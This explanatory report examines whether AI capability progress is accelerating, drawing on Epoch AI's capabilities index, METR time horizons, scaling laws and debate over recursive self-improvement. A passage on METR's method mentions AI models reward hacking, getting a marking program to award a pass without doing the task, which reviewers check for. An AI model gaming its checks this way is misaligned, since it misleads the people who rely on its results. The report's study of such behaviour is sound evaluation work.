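# Is AI capability progress accelerating? Evidence from benchmarks, compute and commercial adoption

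## What would count as acceleration, and the claim in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work with text and computer code have improved quickly since the early 2020s, and the companies that sell them have multiplied their revenue several times over in a single year. Researchers, forecasters and the companies themselves disagree about whether the technology is improving at a rising rate, or at much the same rate as before while only its use has surged. The answer affects forecasts, because a field whose pace keeps rising would reach the same milestone years earlier than one that holds its present pace.

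In this report, capability means what an AI system can do on a given task when someone runs it well, whether or not anybody uses it for that task. Adoption means how many people and firms use AI, how often, and for how much of their work. Either can grow without the other. Adoption grows when a hospital installs a two-year-old model to draft its letters, and capability grows when a company finishes a stronger model, even if it keeps the model in-house. Acceleration in either quantity is an increase in its rate of progress on a stated scale, so fast progress at a constant rate does not count. A trend break is a date at which the fitted slope of a progress measure changes.

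People often confuse fast progress, accelerating progress and wide adoption. A summary on the technology site OODA Loop says AI capability is "accelerating, not plateauing", and cites a coding test on which scores rose from 60% to near 100% in a year, alongside a figure that 88% of organisations have adopted AI. The test scores show fast progress, but we would need the previous year's gain to tell whether it sped up, and scores near 100% leave almost no room to measure further improvement. The adoption figure measures use, not capability. The summary is based on Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), whose co-chairs were more guarded: "The data does not point in a single direction."

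### How developers build and test models

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. At present they are large language models from a few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers build them in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it tries tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the training process rewards success. A reasoning model has learned, largely through RL, to work through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

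A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one in which the model is given a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. In another, the model must reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Models scored about 20% on this paper-reproduction benchmark in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later, meaning that the best models scored too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. Most benchmark tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can check, which a good deal of paid work does not.

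### Linear and logarithmic scales

Whether progress is accelerating depends on which quantity is plotted. One option is the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Suppose the best model's horizon starts at one hour.

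| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 1 hour | 3.3 hours | 10.8 hours | 35 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |

With a four-month doubling time, the horizon multiplies by eight every year. A one-hour horizon gains 7 hours in the first year, 56 in the second and 448 in the third, so a plot in hours curves upward and looks like acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the same data make a straight line. A seven-month doubling time also makes a straight line, but a shallower one, because the horizon multiplies by only about 3.3 a year (2 to the power 12/7). On this scale, acceleration means a move from the shallower line to the steeper one, from about 1.7 doublings a year to 3.

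Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no single axis is the correct one. Comparing the size of two advances requires a scale like Celsius, on which one more unit always means the same amount more, and nobody has such a scale for AI. Lewis compares the time horizon with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The ECI climbs in roughly straight lines and the time horizon climbs exponentially. Lewis calls the two graphs "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis", though people draw opposite conclusions from them. On METR's own tasks, each gain of about six percentage points in the plain score corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon.

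Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Lewis also shows that if minutes measured capability directly, that single update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone believes this, which is a reason to prefer the logarithm of the time horizon as a measure, though not proof that it is right.

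Looking for a sharp break in the trend partly avoids the problem of choosing a scale. Switching from hours to their logarithm can bend a whole curve up or down, but it cannot put a sharp corner into a line that had none, so a break depends less on the choice of axis than a general upward curve does. A break can still be an artefact if the scale joins two different kinds of test. Lewis suspects this of the breaks that both measures show in 2024, because newer benchmarks may separate strong models more finely than older ones did, so that the same real gain produces a larger rise in score. With that caution, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) provides a workable convention, which is to use ECI points unchanged, take the logarithm of the time horizon, and check whether the slope changes.

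### The steady-engineering argument

The case against acceleration starts from how performance improves with training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described this relationship in February 2026 in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said the underlying technology "has gone about as I expected it to go", give or take a year or two, with models moving from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a college student and on towards professional work. He also said that pretraining still brings gains and that RL now follows the same pattern, with performance on contest mathematics and a wide variety of other tasks "log-linear in how long we've trained it".

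Log-linear means that each multiplication of training by the same factor adds the same amount to the score. The formula is S = a + b log T, where S is the score, T is the amount of training, and a and b are constants. If developers multiply T by the same factor g every year, S rises by b log g every year, so exponential growth in training produces linear growth in the score. The score rises faster only if b increases, so that the same multiplication of training adds more to the score, or if g increases, so that training grows faster.

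The next step is to get from a straight line to a surge in use. Tasks differ enormously in how much computing power they demand. The economist Robin Hanson, whom From the New World's *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* quotes, takes these demands to follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms form an ordinary bell curve. Exponential growth in computing power then moves through the bell curve at constant speed. But the number of tasks it passes each year is not constant. Imagine that machines start two standard deviations below the middle and advance half a standard deviation a year. The share of tasks within reach goes from 2% to 7%, 16%, 31% and 50% over four years. The yearly gain climbs from about 4 points to 19 while the underlying advance never changes speed. (Past the middle, it shrinks again.)

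Reliability works in a similar way. If a job takes 100 steps and every step has to succeed, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 13% of such jobs. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.5% it finishes 61%. The error rate has only halved twice, but an employer who would ignore the first model might well pay for the third. Amodei said computer use was still blocking deployment because it "has to pass a point of reliability", even though models had gone from roughly 15% to between 65% and 70% in about fifteen months on OSWorld, a benchmark for operating a computer through its screen.

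So capability can rise steadily while usefulness increases in jumps, and customers respond to usefulness. Amodei distinguishes "one fast exponential that's the capability of the model" from a second, downstream curve, the spread of the model through the economy. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years. Under this argument, adoption could grow that fast even if capability progress had not accelerated.

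Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, applies the same scepticism to the benchmarks. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an essay from 2025, Lambert wrote: "AI capabilities in domains we are measuring aren't accelerating, they're continuing." Benchmark curves look vertical, on this account, because of how the field picks its tests. Researchers publish a benchmark when leading models score between 0 and 5% on it. The companies then treat it as a training goal and pay for new practice data that closely resemble it, and the score shoots up. What an observer sees is one domain after another falling on schedule. Lambert returned to the theme in March 2026, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, expecting the trend to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. That essay also has the best short statement of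 why people on the spot would think otherwise: "The bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential." (A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve: it starts out nearly flat, climbs more and more steeply up to its midpoint, and then levels off.)

The disputed inference, from faster revenue growth to faster capability progress, has credible defenders. "Revenue is my favourite 'benchmark', since it's the hardest to game," Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in spring 2026. Companies that pay for AI are probably getting something useful from it, which a test score cannot show. But Todd also noticed that the leading developers' combined revenue was growing faster mainly because Anthropic, which had long grown faster than the others, had become a larger part of the total. Combined revenue growth can speed up in this way even if no company is growing faster than before and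 no model is improving faster.

The argument shows that a jump in use is compatible with steady progress. It does not show that progress was steady, which would require a measure that does not depend on use. The people whose claims it combines do not hold the pure version of it. In the interview, Amodei complained that the public underrates AI progress, and thought coding models were already speeding up Anthropic's work by 15 to 20%, against perhaps 5% six months earlier. Amodei describes steady progress as "soft, smooth exponentials" and Lambert as something closer to a line, but since neither names an axis, they may have the same future in mind.

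The argument predicts that, on a scale such as the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon, progress should follow one straight line through the years in which use took off. Epoch AI tested this on four measures with data mostly from 2023 onward. One straight line fitted one measure best, and the other three showed strong evidence of a speed-up. At least for mathematics and programming, these results cast doubt on the strict version of the argument, in which only adoption has changed since 2023. A looser version, in which progress moved to a faster rate in 2024 and has been steady since, is still possible, but it is hard to tell apart from the first of the rival views.

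### Three rival views

**One step up.** On this view, reasoning training raised the slope once. In the formula, b rose because developers found a new kind of training with a better return, and the line has been straight since. This view also fit best when Epoch AI compared a single straight line with seven alternatives, including a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and the rest best predicted later results across the three measures that sped up. Another Epoch AI analysis puts the slopes at 14 ECI points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the others.

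This view predicts that new frontier models will stay on the trend line set by the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, with no second break. The fourth measure, from WeirdML, mildly supports it. WeirdML is a benchmark that allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. Developers had not aimed their recent RL at conditions like those, and progress there did not speed up, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The timing fits less well, because Epoch AI dates the break in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. "Reasoning" also covers several changes that arrived together: more RL, more computing power used when answering, and written reasoning itself. It is hard to tell from the data which of these caused the break.

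In a **self-reinforcing speed-up**, AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more, so the slope should keep getting steeper. People often call this recursive self-improvement (RSI). In a note published by METR (2026), two of its researchers found that some writers use the term for any feedback from models to model-building, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. They preferred to ask how strong the feedback is, and whether it is enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

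Whether AI help accelerates progress depends on the strength of that help. Suppose the first doubling of some capability takes four months and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before (4 months, 3.2, 2.56 and so on). Infinitely many doublings would then take 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 months in total, though growth would hit some limit before then. If each doubling instead takes as long as the last, growth is exponential, and if the doublings get longer, the speed-up fades. Weak AI help can at most offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

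Much of the dispute is about how much speeding up one part of the work speeds up the whole. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, the part that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. If AI makes half of a research project ten times as fast and the other half doesn't change, the project runs 1.8 times as fast, and even infinite speed on the first half would only double it. Todd applied similar reasoning to AI companies and estimated that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, since experiments also need computing power. Amodei and Lambert both appeal to Amdahl's law. Amodei uses it to describe a list of obstacles that Anthropic is clearing, while Lambert thinks the obstacles are permanent. He argues that a researcher can usefully direct three or four AI agents, but hardly anyone could think up 300 useful tasks a day.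 In a comment on Lambert's 2025 essay, a reader who expects a rapid takeoff objected that AI that beats people at the whole of AI research would also take over the messy parts, including thinking up tasks.

This view predicts that the slope will keep steepening after 2025, by more than growth in computing power can explain. The best evidence for it so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) infers from this that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement (RSI) could be less than a year away.

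Use is as easy to confuse with progress inside AI companies as it is in the market. OpenAI has reported that its researchers' spending on Codex, its coding agent, was doubling every month, which measures adoption among AI researchers rather than progress. In Lambert's *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026), JS Denain of Epoch AI took the figure as some sign that researchers get a lot of value from the tool, but not as strong evidence of an explosion within six months, and pointed out that they might have moved over from ChatGPT. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop, records that some experts see this kind of use as a sign that full automation of AI research is on its way, while others see it as "a mundane extension of existing software tools". Patel asked Amodei why the leading companies keep trading places every few months if the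 best coding model gives its owner such an advantage in building the next one. Amodei answered that the effect had until recently been too small to notice.

**Capability ahead of use.** The third view reverses the steady-engineering argument that a surge in use makes progress look faster than it is. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect use to trail far behind what the models can do. They divide a technology's development into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in the law journal Jotwell gives an example of each: a new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Most of what generative AI has produced so far is invention. In slides in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses a "big gap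 between models and products" and adds that evaluating a model does not reveal whether a product built on it is useful.

One can test this view occupation by occupation. If it is right, models should do well on the relevant benchmarks years before most people in the occupation rely on AI for the core of their work. The view is compatible with steady progress, a single jump or runaway growth in capability. It does imply that strong or weak sales are not reliable evidence of how fast the technology is improving.

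Amodei accepts that the lag exists but disputes its length. A large company starts using a new tool months later than a small one because it has to get the tool past its lawyers and security staff and then roll it out to, say, 3,000 developers. Even after AI reaches the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei allowed, trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two to arrive, and conceivably five. Patel doubted that diffusion explains much. He argued that an AI can read a company's entire message archive in minutes, and a firm can copy an AI worker it has already vetted, so taking one on ought to be easier than hiring a person, which firms do all the time. If Patel is right, slow adoption is partly due to a weakness in AI capability that the benchmarks miss.

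## Combined benchmark scores

Each of these views is a claim about the rate of progress over several years, and hardly any single test stays useful long enough to measure it. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A test that suited the models of 2021 is too easy to rank those of 2026, and the 2021 models would all have scored near zero on a test hard enough for the newer ones.

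### What goes wrong with a single benchmark

A benchmark doesn't show the difference in capability between two models if both score near zero or near full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each case. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better than GPT-1. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, released four months apart, would probably both get close to full marks on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019.

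Widening a test's range of difficulty has limited benefit when the number of questions is fixed. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. Questions of about equal difficulty separate models very finely, but only models near that level. If the difficulty varies widely, the test can compare models across a wider range of ability, but it has only a few questions at each level, so the results are noisy.

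Contamination is a different problem. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers spread across the web and into the training data for later models, which can then recall answers instead of working them out. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on an old test, so contamination inflates their scores most and makes progress look faster than it was. Epoch AI warns that developers can also optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make its index overrate their models. It sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

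Two scores reported for the same benchmark may not come from the same test. Results depend on the wording of the prompt, how much computing power the model may use while answering, and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and feeds results back to it. Ho and colleagues took some of their data from outside sources, which generally used different scaffolds for different models. Faulty questions keep the highest possible score on some benchmarks below 100%, and a model that guesses on a multiple-choice test with four options scores about 25%.

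### How the index joins benchmarks together

The ECI avoids saturation by linking benchmarks of different difficulty. Results from models that have taken both an easy benchmark and a harder one show how far apart the two are. The index can then place a recent model that took only the harder benchmark on the same scale as an early model that took only the easy one. Epoch AI says the index links 41 benchmarks.

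The mathematics comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that makes it possible to compare people who sat different exam papers. The formula is:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

- P is the expected score, between 0 and 1.
- θ (theta) is the model's capability.
- b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as θ. A model whose θ equals b scores 50%.
- a is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination. When a is large, a small difference in capability makes a large difference to the score.
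- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

In an exam, P would be one candidate's chance of answering one question correctly. The ECI treats a whole benchmark as a single question and the average score on it as P, because only average scores are available for many benchmarks.

In a simple example, model A scores 73% on a benchmark called Easy and 2% on one called Hard, and model B scores 95% and 50%. That makes four known scores and six unknowns (two capabilities, two difficulties and two slopes), so we set Easy's slope to 1 and its difficulty to 0. We can then calculate each model's capability, θ, from its Easy score, P, by inverting the logistic function, which gives θ = ln(P/(1 − P)). A's capability is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and B's is about 3. Since B scores 50% on Hard, Hard's difficulty, b, must equal B's capability, so b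 = 3. A's capability is two units below that, and the logarithm for its 2% score is about −4. Hard's slope, a, therefore satisfies a × (1 − 3) = −4, so a = 2.

Nobody has tested model C on Easy, but it scores 88% on Hard, so the logarithm is 2 and θ = 3 + 2/2 = 4. The formula also gives the score C would have got on Easy.

| | Model A (θ = 1) | Model B (θ = 3) | Model C (θ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
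| Easy (a = 1, b = 0) | 73% | 95% | 98% (predicted) |
| Hard (a = 2, b = 3) | 2% | 50% | 88% |

On the common scale, B is two units above A, and C is one unit above B. On Easy, the gains are 22 percentage points and then 3, so someone who looked only at that benchmark might conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to matching all the known scores. They fixed WinoGrande's slope and difficulty, as the example does with Easy. For the public index, Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the results have no built-in trend over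 time.

Every score in the index affects every other, so new results change old scores, and a lead of a point or two means little. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 152.0. In the September 2026 data they had 153.1 and 153.3, so their order had reversed although neither model had changed.

A single number also omits some differences between models. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounts for about 81% of the variation in scores, and some of its errors are systematic. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

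### The bend in 2024

To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record on the index. It fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet. The best fit put that point at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it, which is 1.85 times as fast. Epoch rounds this 85% increase up to 90% in its headline.

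A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch also compared them on AIC and BIC, standard scores that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both, though not overwhelmingly, with the evidence on BIC favouring it by about 6 to 1. Epoch then resampled the data 2,000 times, and the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. The size and date of the speed-up are very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

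With only seventeen data points, a search for changes in trend can find some that aren't real. Ho and colleagues ran a similar search on simulated data with no acceleration, and it reported one 38% of the time on average. On the real scores, it found a 1.95-fold acceleration, also starting in April 2024, just below their threshold of 2. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations and then checking those against other evidence. METR's time horizons provide some, since they show a 40% acceleration, though Epoch dates it to October 2024. The oldest scores are also less certain. Epoch AI advises caution with every estimate from before 2023, and the interval around GPT-3.5's score of 118.6 runs from 104 to 122.

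### Eight curves and four measures

Progress can speed up gradually as well as at a single bend. A continuously steepening curve would also fit the data better than a single straight line. Epoch did not test such a curve in its search for a break, but it did in its April 2026 report.

Epoch AI used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices it built for this analysis. One index combines mathematics results from FrontierMath, MATH Level 5, a mock American school competition, and MathArena. The other uses WeirdML V2. Both apply the item-response formula, this time to individual questions. Epoch first rescaled the WeirdML scores so that pure guessing counts as 0 and the best attainable result as 1.

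How often companies release models can distort a fit, since ten small releases look busier than two big ones even if they end at the same place. So Epoch prepared each data set in four ways:

- only the models that set a record when they came out
- only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each calendar day
- the same daily series, with straight lines drawn between the records

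The main conclusions held in all four. Epoch then fitted eight curves to each data set. In the table, y is the score, t is time in years and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = m + nt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of pace |
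| Log-augmented | y = m + t(n + k ln t) | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = m + nt + kt² | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = m + n(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | The pace rises, more or less sharply depending on p |
| Exponential | y = m + ne^(kt) | The pace multiplies by the same factor every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = m + n/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at a finite date |

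A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch judged the curves on their forecasts. For the ECI, it fitted all eight curves to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's forecasts were from the scores of later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and forecast again, repeating this to the end of the data, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch measured the error as the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which makes large misses count more than small ones. It chose in advance to use forecasts of up to six months as its main test. Six months is long enough to test a forecast meaningfully and short enough to allow several rounds in only a few years of data. Epoch also checked whether leaving out any single model would change which curve forecast best.

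The best fit used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started higher, with a one-off jump, and then improved two to three times as fast. On each of the three measures that sped up, taken alone, several of the steepening curves fit about as well, so it remains open whether progress moved onto a steeper line or is still curving upward. The two-line fit also had an advantage because Epoch sorted the models into reasoning and non-reasoning before fitting it, whereas most of the other curves used only dates and scores.

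The jump may explain why the earlier analysis put the break five months before the first reasoning models. The two lines in that analysis had to meet, so a sudden jump in September 2024 could only appear as a climb that began earlier. In Epoch AI's trend lines from September 2026, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 on the day o1-preview and o1-mini came out, and the line for other models was at 132.6. The jump was therefore 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the older rate.

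But models without reasoning training sped up too. Epoch's slope for them, 6 points a year, averages a slow period and a fast one. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and thirteen months later GPT-4 Turbo held the record with 127.6. Over the next eleven months, the record for non-reasoning models rose 10 points to GPT-4.5's 137.6, or about 11 points a year. Some of this difference may come from error in GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 121 to 130. If the true score was lower, early progress was faster than it appears. If the score is about right, reasoning training can't fully explain the 2024 speed-up.

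### The line since the break

Since September 2024, the record has followed a line of about 14 points a year closely.

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

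The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, which came out roughly halfway through the period, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. No later model had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August 2026, when the trend line had reached 164.5. The record was then two points below the trend line, still inside Epoch's 90% prediction interval.

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is not in the September data, then took the lead with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on 164. Astra's score is close to Epoch's trend line, which rises from 165 at the beginning of September to 168 in mid-November. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places.

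These scores fit a single step up in pace better than a self-reinforcing speed-up, which should by now be bending the line upward again. They might not yet show a very recent change. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubling of the pace took two to three months to show up with moderate noise, and longer with more. The public index also excludes unreleased models.

### Where the gains are

WeirdML V2 is the only one of Epoch's four measures that did not show acceleration. Much recent RL probably helps most when a model can run its code, read the error message and try again many times, so a limit of five attempts without outside tools would hide a good part of the improvement. A simpler explanation is that there is little earlier data, which leaves the earlier slope so uncertain that a real change might not stand out. The result is weak evidence that progress stayed steady on this kind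 of task, and it does not overturn the results from the other three measures.

The speed-up may be limited to certain kinds of work. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately targeted. Computers can often check answers automatically in both fields, and RL depends on such checks to determine rewards. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without these checks. The ECI includes benchmarks for story writing, video and games, but Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

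Epoch also calculates versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the results differ between them. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. All three fields have many tasks with checkable answers, and there is no comparable index for fields such as teaching or management. Hong tested six models, including the top two on the ECI, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This result concerns the level of capability rather than its pace, but it is a reason not to treat the index as a measure of ability to do work in general.

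### Equal points and equal gains

The ECI has no natural unit, and some of the consequences are harmless. Adding a constant to every θ and b leaves a(θ − b) unchanged, as does multiplying every θ and b by a constant and dividing every a by it. Epoch could therefore choose the values 130 and 150 for convenience. If it had chosen 0 and 1, every slope would be different, but the ratio between any two slopes would be the same, so the speed-up would still be 1.85 times.

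A more serious problem is that the even spacing of the ECI scale comes from a logistic function that Epoch assumed. Epoch describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. It adds that other quantities need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, for instance, 5 points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean nearly three doublings.

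Suppose we measure capability by φ = e^θ instead, and difficulty by β = e^b. The formula becomes P = φ^a/(φ^a + β^a), which predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark. Models A, B and C from the example now have capabilities of about 2.7, 20 and 55. The step from A to B was twice as big as the step from B to C on the old scale, but it is half as big on the new one. We can't tell from benchmark results which scale is right. A steady gain of 14 points a year would be exponential growth on the new scale, and a slowdown on a scale that compresses high values. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on such methods, lists "link freedom" and the possibility that ability has several dimensions among the methods' caveats.

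A change in the mix of tests might also have made both the ECI and the time horizon rise faster in 2024, in which case they don't confirm each other. METR's method, like the ECI's, fits a logistic curve to results from several sets of tasks. Around 2024, researchers published many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Adding such tests gives these skills more weight in a single-number index, so reasoning models' scores start to rise faster. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, so it matters how many tests a subject happens to have. Epoch's other two measures are not fully independent either, since the ECI already contains WeirdML and most of the benchmarks in the mathematics index.

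The spacing of the scores is a convention, so the best reply is to work out which spacing would remove the bend. Each point below about 127 would have to count for 1.85 times as much as a point above it. The step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo would then be as big as the step from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model released about a year later. Some users might accept that, but the spacing would also have to change abruptly at the score the record had reached in spring 2024. A smooth change of scale can't produce such an abrupt change, though a change in the mix of tests could.

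This reply works only if the trend really has a sharp bend. Epoch could not rule out curves that steepen smoothly, and a smooth change of scale can straighten those. The WeirdML index uses the same formula and came out straight, so the formula alone does not produce bends, but a single benchmark can't show whether joining different ones does. A better check would be a fixed set of tests that could distinguish stronger from weaker models both before and after 2024. Epoch names the shortage of benchmarks with that range as the main limit on its analysis. The claim that depends least on the choice of scale is the narrower one that the best models have improved on the available tests considerably faster since 2024 than before, above all in mathematics and programming.

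## The length of task that AI can complete

ECI points have no meaning outside the index, whereas METR's time horizons are measured in minutes and hours of human work. This makes METR's results much easier to picture, but each doubling of the time horizon may not be an equal gain in capability.

### How METR measures it

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from three collections: HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA. The SWAA tasks are short enough to measure models from before 2023. Most of the 170 tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and examples include writing a function and training a classifier. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result.

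METR then hires professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Around four people usually attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. When it has no valid timings, for instance because too few people succeeded, it uses an expert's estimate, as it did for 29% of the tasks in its January 2026 set. These professionals have never seen the project before, so they probably take longer than a regular team member would. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.

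The AI then attempts the same tasks six times each, with the same instructions and marking. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where the AI gets the marking program to award a pass without doing the task properly. The AI's working time doesn't count, though when it succeeds it is usually several times faster than a person.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the AI's results:

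ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, in minutes, α is the AI's ability, and β is how much the logarithm of the AI's odds of success falls each time t doubles. Suppose the fit for an imaginary AI gives α = 4.2 and β = 0.7.

| Human time | 1 min | 4 min | 16 min | 64 min | 4.3 hours | 17 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
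| Chance of success | 99% | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |

The curve crosses 50% where the right-hand side is zero, at log₂ t = 4.2/0.7 = 6, so the 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.4, which is twice β, so the 80% horizon is two doublings shorter, at 16 minutes. The gap is wide because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. A model that fails half of hour-long tasks still fails a fifth of those a quarter as long. If a new version raises α by 0.7, both horizons double, to 128 and 32 minutes. They grow at the same rate as long as β stays the same.

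The gap was wider still for OpenAI's GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists its horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, each about a quarter longer than the previous records of 1 hour 50 minutes and 20 minutes. The 80% figures are somewhat less certain, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests they may be about 20% too low.

The logistic curve is convenient, but it doesn't explain why AI fails. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming problems and also fits a curve in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a human takes. Both curves ranked the models in much the same order. But under exponential decay, a model's 80% horizon is always 32% of its 50% horizon, and GPT-5's was only 18%.

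A model with a 50% horizon of two hours fails about half its attempts at two-hour tasks, partly because it consistently fails some of the tasks and partly because its results on others vary from run to run. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this across all the models. If each run succeeded independently, with the probability given by the curve used to estimate the horizon, all of an AI's runs on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. In METR's data they have the same result 83% of the time, so a horizon depends more on which tasks an AI can do than on chance differences between runs.

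The right success rate depends on the purpose. Lewis points out that any chance of success at something like a scientific breakthrough would be transformative. Many employers would want 99%, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

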